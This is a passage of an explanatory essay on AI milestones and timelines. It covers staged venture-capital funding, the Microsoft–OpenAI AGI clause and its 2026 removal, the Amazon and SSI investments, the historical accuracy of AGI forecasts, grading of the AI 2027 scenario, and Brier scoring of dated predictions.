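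An invented example shows how much the option to stop can be worth. A project costs $50 million and has a one-in-five chance of returning $200 million. Otherwise it returns nothing. An investor who pays the whole sum at once gets back $40 million on average, a loss of $10 million. Now suppose the first $10 million pays for a prototype, and the investor pays the remaining $40 million only if the prototype passes a test. Four projects in ten produce a working prototype, and half of those go on to succeed. Projects without a working prototype never succeed.

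| How the investor pays | Average cost | Average return | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | $50m | $40m | −$10m |
| In two stages, with a reliable test | $26m | $40m | $14m |
| In two stages, but half of the hopeless projects pass | $38m | $40m | $2m |
| In two stages, but half of the promising projects fail | $18m | $20m | $2m |

With a reliable test, the option to stop is worth $24 million, because six times out of ten the investor avoids wasting $40 million. Most of that benefit disappears if hopeless projects can pass the test. A founder who needs the next payment has an incentive to polish the demonstration, as Martin Marietta's engineers did for DARPA. The benefit also shrinks if promising projects fail the test, which Goertzel and Wigmore feared would happen to a half-built AGI. If the test has both faults, the investor again loses $10 million on average.

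In practice, investors do seem to monitor companies most closely when they risk losing the most. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 companies backed by venture capital. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with heavy research spending and few tangible assets, where a failed project may leave nothing to sell. Gompers also found that investors kept the option to stop funding projects that had little chance of reaching the stock market.

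Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies, made by 14 American venture capital firms between 1986 and 1999. The investors committed a median of $4.5 million in each round and paid a median of $3.6 million when the round closed. The gap was especially large the first time a company raised venture capital. Some contracts released the rest of the money only when the company reached a performance milestone, and others gave the investors more control if the company did badly. If it did very well, the investors gave up most of their control but kept their share of the profits. The two economists already knew all 14 firms, which were probably better than average, so the contracts may have been unusually careful.

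Over a third of these investments went to companies with no revenue yet, so investors can write useful milestones long before a company has sales. But Kaplan and Stromberg also concluded that no contract covers everything that might happen, which is why investors care so much about who will be in control when something unforeseen happens. An investor can also stage the money without a written milestone, by funding a year or two of work and leaving the founder to raise another round at whatever price investors will then accept.

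### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and chose Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the history of the idea behind the term "pre-AGI", which was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

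The AGI clause is almost the reverse of a venture capital milestone. A founder who reaches a milestone normally gets more money, and the investors keep their claim on the profits. Under the clause, the investor would have lost its licence if OpenAI had achieved AGI. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running the company for the benefit of humanity.

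The clause needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which resembles Nilsson's employment test without the list of jobs. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake could dispute the meaning of "most" for years. According to Willison, journalists reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had instead defined AGI by a sum of money. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

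Accountants can measure profits, although they would have had to estimate what a system was *capable* of earning. But $100 billion in profits is a strange definition of AGI, because a company could earn that much from excellent narrow software, or build a general system and give it away. The figure makes more sense as a repayment term, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors everything it owed them.

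OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, since it stood to gain from announcing AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any such announcement. OpenAI (2025) didn't name the panel's members or publish a definition for them to apply. The agreement added a grader, one of the six parts of a checkable milestone, but outsiders still couldn't see the test or the pass mark. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contractual definition hadn't changed.

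Two months later the companies removed AGI from the main terms, in an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. (Azure, in the table below, is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and the API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.)

| Microsoft's rights | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
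| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Exclusive sale of the API through Azure | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right, though the full contract is still private.

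### Why both companies gave up the trigger

The companies publicly explained the change only in general terms, such as flexibility, certainty and predictability, but the contract suggests more specific reasons. Microsoft could have lost a large income at an unpredictable time if a small expert panel had decided that OpenAI had built AGI, a question that divides the field. OpenAI might have gone on paying indefinitely if the panel never agreed that it had. A fixed year and a cap protect both companies from these risks without requiring them to agree on what AGI is.

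OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if its leaders had expected a panel to verify AGI around then, they accepted more than two extra years of payments. This may be a sign that they weren't counting on an early verdict. The evidence is weak because OpenAI hasn't published the size of the cap on payments, and a low cap could have been worth more to the company than stopping payments early.

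The companies also had a more immediate reason to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, and Microsoft had considered suing over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April amendment as at least the third since the start of 2025. The companies may have dropped the AGI clause partly because they were already renegotiating the contract to settle a dispute about cloud computing.

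### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's deal with OpenAI, signed on 27 February 2026, looked much more like an ordinary staged investment. Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion, in OpenAI's words, "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

Under a letter between the two companies, included in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), either a stock market listing by OpenAI or a "Mandatory Funding Event" could oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon would have five business days from OpenAI's notice to pay. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event in the public copy, along with other events that could hold up the purchase. The obligation would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their commercial collaboration.

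While OpenAI and Amazon were still negotiating, three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives told The Information that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. After the signing, The Verge and others suspected that the redacted text referred to AGI. But Altman said on CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this to mean that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause.

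Altman's remark fits the Microsoft contract better than the Amazon letter. Microsoft's rights would have ended once AGI was reached, whereas the milestone in the letter would have required Amazon to start paying. So he didn't strictly rule out AGI as Amazon's milestone. The terms may also have changed between the early report and the signing. Outsiders don't know what the milestone was.

Whatever the event was, the contract gave it consequences that the laboratories' own targets lack. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and either company could ask a Delaware court to enforce the purchase. A judge might then have had to rule on whether the event had happened, which would be a good reason for lawyers to choose something easier to establish than AGI. The other conditions legible in the public copy concern matters that courts routinely handle, such as regulatory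 approval, bankruptcy and the sale of the company.

The question never reached a court, because Amazon has since paid the whole sum. It invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion in July, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which summarises the quarterly report Amazon filed on 31 July. OpenAI hadn't gone public, and 张, again relaying the Financial Times, reports that it hadn't met the other condition, a major AI breakthrough, either. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon's filing doesn't identify any milestone that released the money. Amazon didn't need one, since the letter allowed it to buy the shares at any time.

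Amazon paid its $35 billion surprisingly early by the logic of staged finance. An investor interested only in the shares would have had good reason to wait, because the letter fixed the price at about $688 a share. Amazon could have watched OpenAI for another two years and still bought at that price, provided the agreement lasted.

But Amazon also wants OpenAI as a customer. Under the wider deal, OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use large amounts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the investment as trading capital for computing demand and cloud growth. The timing fits this account, since 张 reports that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after the April amendment had freed OpenAI to use other clouds. Amazon seems to have cared more about this change in a competitor's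 contract than about any result in AI research.

### Safe Superintelligence

Some laboratories have raised billions of dollars without publishing any milestones. One is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he resigned from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They planned to release nothing before building a safe superintelligence. The milestones section of *Safe Superintelligence*, a web page by SSI's investor Sequoia Capital, lists only "Founded 2024" and "Partnered 2024".

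SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. It reportedly raised another $2 billion by March 2025, and its valuation reached about $30 billion that year. In July 2026 it announced a "substantial" investment by Nvidia. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

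FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* estimates SSI's total funding at about $8 billion, which matches the three rounds above. 智东西 cites PitchBook data showing $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would make the total about $12 billion. Either total is very large for a company of roughly 50 people that has released no model, product or paper in more than two years. A rumoured release in August 2026 didn't happen, and FutureSearch gives SSI a 3 per cent chance of showing anything before the end of the year.

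SSI's investors still staged their money in the looser sense, because Sutskever had to return for new rounds and each investor could refuse. Between the first two rounds, SSI's valuation rose about sixfold without any public result, though investors may have seen private ones. Nvidia decided to invest after getting close access to SSI's secret research. SSI announced that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling", which may well be true but can't be checked by outsiders.

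SSI's only public target with a number and a date is for computing power. The company said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. By July 2027, outsiders might be able to judge whether the computers have arrived, but they will still know very little about how SSI uses them.

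### What investors relied on instead

SSI has no revenue, so its founder's record must have counted for a lot with investors. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in neural networks, and later led much of the research behind OpenAI's GPT models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned AlexNet when he announced the investment. These are past milestones that others have already assessed, but they come from different projects. SSI is also looking for a method that is supposed to differ from the one that made Sutskever famous, so his record is a limited guide to its prospects.

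Sutskever isn't the only researcher who can raise a large sum on reputation. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company with 43 staff that aims to speed up science with AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, describes the money as a seed round, normally the first and smallest investment in a new company.

Like Amazon, Nvidia also had a commercial interest. SSI used to depend mainly on Google's chips and will now get access to Nvidia's newest ones. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, sees this as a way of winning the laboratory away from a competitor. A supplier can benefit from such a deal even if the laboratory never reaches its goal, because the laboratory will need chips as long as it keeps trying. Suppliers therefore have less use for research milestones than an investor who will be paid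 only if the research works. But SSI's earlier backers included ordinary venture capital firms, so suppliers' motives can't explain all of its funding.

Unlike SSI, OpenAI has a business with customers, so investors can follow its monthly sales, which are much easier to audit than progress toward AGI. The Microsoft contract also moved toward financial measures. Its AGI trigger became a profit figure, and the remaining terms are a percentage of revenue, a cap and a year.

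### Does a public roadmap help to raise money?

OpenAI is the obvious company to check for an effect, because it published dated targets between very large funding rounds. In October 2025, when Altman announced the research intern target, Microsoft's 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. By February 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, excluding the money they were about to invest. In November, two months after it declared the intern target met, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* reports that the company had first sought $1.5 trillion, and attributes the shortfall to investors' cooling enthusiasm for AI.

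The figures don't show whether the targets caused the rise. OpenAI didn't get the price it wanted despite meeting one of them, but that doesn't show that the targets had no effect. OpenAI's models, its sales and the whole market for AI shares changed over the same 13 months, and any of these could easily have had a larger effect than an announcement about an intern.

The studies of venture capital don't settle the question either, because they show that investors value milestones but concern private terms between founders and investors. A laboratory can give its investors a detailed schedule and publish nothing, and SSI may have done so. The redactions in Amazon's letter show that the public doesn't see every milestone in a contract, even when a company has to file it with a regulator.

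The famous cases are also a biased sample. Most founders who raised nothing don't appear in the news, whether they published a roadmap or kept their plans secret. OpenCog is an exception, since it published a dated timetable and then failed to raise the money it wanted. A fair test would compare founders with similar records, with and without public milestones, and would include those who failed to raise money. A few giant laboratories show only that someone with Sutskever's reputation can raise billions without a public roadmap.

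Public milestones are probably most useful for raising money from people who can't look inside the project. Nvidia could ask to see SSI's research before investing, but a small donor or someone who buys shares after a public listing can't. Congress was in a similar position with Strategic Computing, which is why Cooper wanted target dates. An unknown researcher has no past result like AlexNet to show and no chip maker asking to see the work, so a small milestone that an outsider has checked may be the best substitute for a reputation.

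## How accurate have announced AI timelines been?

A small donor who can't see a project's research can at least check how earlier forecasts turned out. Researchers have been announcing AI timelines since the 1950s, so some are now old enough to judge.

### The early predictions

The best-known early dates come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions they made in a 1957 lecture. They said that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. They had some grounds for optimism, since they had already helped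 write a program that found mathematical proofs, and a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music.

Only the chess prediction came with a test that everyone already accepted. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. By 2026 AI systems were proving important new theorems, nearly 60 years late. Simon and Newell never explained what made a theorem important, though, so someone could argue that an earlier program had qualified.

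In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email to a professor who had asked about a lecture, Simon (1998) recommended reading the whole text to understand its predictions. This is good advice for early AI forecasts in general. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of these forecasts in their original sources, points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Simon was still far too optimistic, but he wasn't clearly predicting AGI.

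Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". People more often quote a bolder forecast from Life magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Other researchers thought that a little wishful, and many of them predicted 15 years instead. Minsky denied making the statement and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and imagines a robot exploring the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, although the forecast he did write in 1967 also failed. He later recalled thinking that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred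 years", a range too wide to have been proved wrong.

The mathematician I. J. Good pushed his published forecast back 16 years between 1962 and 1970. In 1962 he guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

These men weren't typical of their field. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. About 27 per cent expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50 years. The last group was right, since nobody had built such a machine by 2022.

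### Is AGI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, rather than relying on famous anecdotes. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median if a group of experts answered. If a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

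The predictions disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the expected death. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of 33 by non-experts. A date in that range is close enough to make the work sound relevant, but the forecaster may well have retired before anyone can check it. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no detectable advantage over non-experts.

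Part of that conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the label "expert authority" instead, which described how someone had arrived at a date. It covered both experts who gave a hunch without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts, and Good, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by group.

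| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The joke is partly true. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead were more common than others in every group except the last, but nearly two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range. People trying to build AGI chose dates in that range twice as often as other AI researchers did.

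AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a problem with comparing current predictions to failed ones. Suppose that in 1990 ten people predicted AGI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 40. By 2012 the first two groups have been proved wrong, but nobody can yet judge the third. The failed predictions will look short-sighted as a group simply because long ones take longer to fail, so they can't show whether people making predictions today share the same faults.

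According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages, claims that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It added a few predictions that the original dataset had missed, and ended up with 65. The median date, by Armstrong's method, stayed at 2030. But the sample is still narrow, since Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

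A forecaster can keep saying "20 years" without being evasive. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year should always expect an even chance of seeing it within 20 years. AI Impacts considers the evidence that forecasters deliberately repeat such dates weak. It has better evidence that people who volunteer predictions sound more optimistic than people who are asked for them. In its comparison, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. AGI projects announce dates voluntarily and employ the most optimistic group in the table, so readers have two reasons to expect those dates to be early.

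### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario with many dated details can be graded long before its final date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

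Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They gave each prediction a pace, where 100 per cent means that progress matched the scenario's schedule and 50 per cent means that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, and a July update raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

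The average combines predictions of very different accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace gives estimates of the new dates. The scenario appeared in April 2025, and its final transformation runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 32 months later. At a pace of 65 per cent, those waits become about 32 and 49 months, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to May 2029.

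| Pace | Programming fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

These dates depend on how the graders combine their measures. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned computing power. Counting all 15 equally would have given an average pace of 75 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by subject first so that computing power wouldn't dominate. That choice is sensible, but it moves the end date by six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. By then the graders had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been disappointing.

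### Why stretching the dates can mislead

Dividing by the pace assumes that AI will keep progressing at the same fraction of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect this, because they thought the growth of computing power and research staff would slow. Their adjusted dates for the transformation ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

AI could also speed up its own development. In the scenario, most of the major developments in 2027 come from AI systems doing AI research. A low benchmark score in 2025 is weak evidence of how strong that effect will be once it begins. Simply stretching the timeline, which lengthens the 11 months from automated programming to superintelligence to 17, assumes that the early delay will carry over.

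By November 2026 the stretched dates already looked doubtful. METR guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the pace of software research by about 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In August their estimates of this speedup had been well behind the scenario.

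Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. Now all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They might have overreacted, since so much depends on a single estimate from METR. But if that estimate is right, a grader who had averaged dozens of measures and lengthened the timeline would have missed the most important one.

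### Were most forecasters too slow?

By autumn 2026, the evidence suggested that most forecasters had underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who expected the slowest progress, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader promised a result in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

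| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn $90 billion a year, annualised, by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI will manage three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability, on METR's measure | AI did so by April 2026 |
| Todd: AI will score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | AI scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
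| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company will earn $38 billion a year, annualised, in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| AI researchers: AI will solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in less than two years, and that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at *every* task was 2047, seven years earlier than the date for solving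 such a math problem. The surveys were separate, but expecting the harder achievement first is so odd that respondents probably hadn't thought hard about either date.

Mathematics may have been especially hard to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which mostly takes money and work, from "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved. Todd, who had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, admits expecting a wider gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and making original discoveries.

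Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point. A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 was also much more accurate on benchmarks than Todd's examples suggest. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. Respondents overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent forecast, 81 actual) and underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test (62 forecast, 82 actual). Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion.

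These people had chosen to answer a long survey about AI, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They probably followed the field more closely than the superforecasters did. Todd's 18 months were also a period of unusually fast progress. Someone grading forecasts in the late 1970s would have concluded that AI researchers were hopelessly optimistic.

### One hit in five

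AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, reached a very different verdict from Todd's. The 15 August 2026 issue of its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 claims. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

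Part of the difference comes from the choice of claims. The Ledger deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. Todd mostly looked at numerical questions that many people had answered, including cautious people. The Ledger also had only five settled claims, so a sixth that came true would have raised the success rate from 20 to 33 per cent. Claims with the earliest deadlines tend to be settled first, as with the short predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Seven of the Ledger's claims were still open, including two about 2029.

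Todd's standard and a strict ledger also treat lateness differently. If a company leader promises ten things within six months and they all arrive after a year, the leader was a little too optimistic by Todd's standard, but a strict ledger would show ten misses. Both are accurate. The length of the delay is more useful to a reader deciding when to prepare for the technology, while an investor whose contract expires after six months needs to know whether the deadline was met.

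The wording of the test can matter even more. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger counted the claim as true only if demand for human radiologists, or their number, had fallen by about 2021. The number of American radiologists rose by 17 per cent between 2014 and 2023, so the Ledger recorded a miss. That test is fair to Hinton's advice, which would have made a shortage worse, but it doesn't measure whether software could read scans more accurately than radiologists, which is closer to what he predicted. Two AI models check the Ledger's verdicts, but they can agree about the evidence without examining the choice of test.

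Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon be writing 90 per cent of code. The Ledger treats this as a claim about 2025 and marks it as missed. But "90 per cent of code" could mean code written worldwide, at software companies, or at laboratories such as Anthropic. A grader also has to decide whether AI "wrote" a line that a person then corrected. The table uses invented figures for a single day to show how much these choices affect the result.

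| What the grader counts | Share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All new code at one AI laboratory, including AI drafts that people later changed | 92% | Hit |
| New code at the same laboratory, counting only AI's lines that nobody changed | 61% | Missed |
| All new code in the world | 30% | Missed |

"Code" without a qualifier probably means all code, so the Ledger's verdict is reasonable. But Amodei's supporters and critics could both honestly cite figures for their side. He could have prevented most of the argument by specifying the companies, the unit and who would do the counting.

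Measurements of how much AI helps with programming differ just as much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 in which people estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as fast. A METR study found a gain of between 4 and 20 per cent. The staff probably overestimated their gains. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Whether a forecast about "AI-assisted productivity" comes true or fails badly could therefore depend on the measure used.

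Some predictions are hard to grade even when everyone agrees on the facts. The Ledger marks Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. *2025 in AI predictions*, another review, calls it "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate.

### How to score a dated probability

A verdict of hit or miss treats every prediction as though the forecaster had been certain. A forecaster who gives a probability can get partial credit, and the usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Write the probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1. Let *o* be 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. The score is

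(*p* − *o*)²

and a lower score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. To grade several forecasts, take the average.

The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its own models' dangers in several areas that year. OpenAI did so in three of them.

| Danger | Median probability | Happened? | Brier score |
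|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| AI acting independently | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

Forecasters did slightly worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent to every question. Most of their error came from the biology question, where they hadn't expected models to give much help to non-experts. Three questions are far too few to rank anybody. Nobody could score the forecast on a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year, which is another problem with letting a project change its own test.

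A laboratory gets its best expected score by publishing the probability it believes. Suppose it privately thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a target. If it publishes 30 per cent, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If it publishes 60 per cent to impress investors, its expected score rises to 0.30, which is worse. But a laboratory can't be scored if it says only that a target is "plausible", as Altman did about the research intern. OpenAI's success would score 0.36 if he meant 40 per cent and 0.04 if he meant 80 per cent.

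A single score can still mislead. If AI's September 2026 solution holds up, Todd's 7 per cent for a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027 scores 0.86, which is very poor. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so McLau scores 0.36, but Todd would have scored almost perfectly by giving 7 per cent for 2025. A fair comparison requires asking both forecasters the same questions, preferably many, with the same deadlines.

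Forecasts of AGI itself are the hardest to grade, because the question can be settled only once and perhaps not for decades. Graders have to rely on shorter-term questions, which may not distinguish between people who disagree about the long run. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores gave almost no sign of whose long-run forecast was right.

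## What does a missed timeline cost those who announced it?

OpenCog's 2011 schedule had intermediate stages, so outsiders could check it without waiting for AGI. OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's project, aimed to combine several AI methods, such as logical reasoning and the evolution of small programs, around a shared memory. The schedule's last date for human-level AGI passed in 2021.

| Due | Planned result | What the developers had by then |
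|---|---|---|
| 2012 | An agent with roughly a toddler's intelligence | Characters that could carry out simple plans in a game world |
| 2018 | An artificial scientist | Tools that helped human researchers analyse genetic data |
| 2019–2021 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | Plans for a thorough redesign, called OpenCog Hyperon |

The schedule depended on the project finding enough money and on its design being right. Both conditions came up when readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether to take the dates seriously. A sceptic said that promising AGI within a decade was an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence. An OpenCog developer answered that the team had published its design in detail, and that the design "doesn't require any major new conceptual breakthroughs". The developer conceded that the work might take years longer than planned, but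 thought it unlikely to need more than about 20 years "given adequate funding".

The developers saw the stages as a sign that they had thought the work through and weren't promising AGI in a few years. The sceptic cared about the last date and thought the steps before it made it no more believable. Another participant gave the claim about a 12 per cent chance and called it ambitious but not that extraordinary. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.014, which is excellent. Nobody can score the schedule this way because it included no probabilities, and the developer's looser estimate of 20 years doesn't end until about 2031.

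### Can anyone test "we were not funded"?

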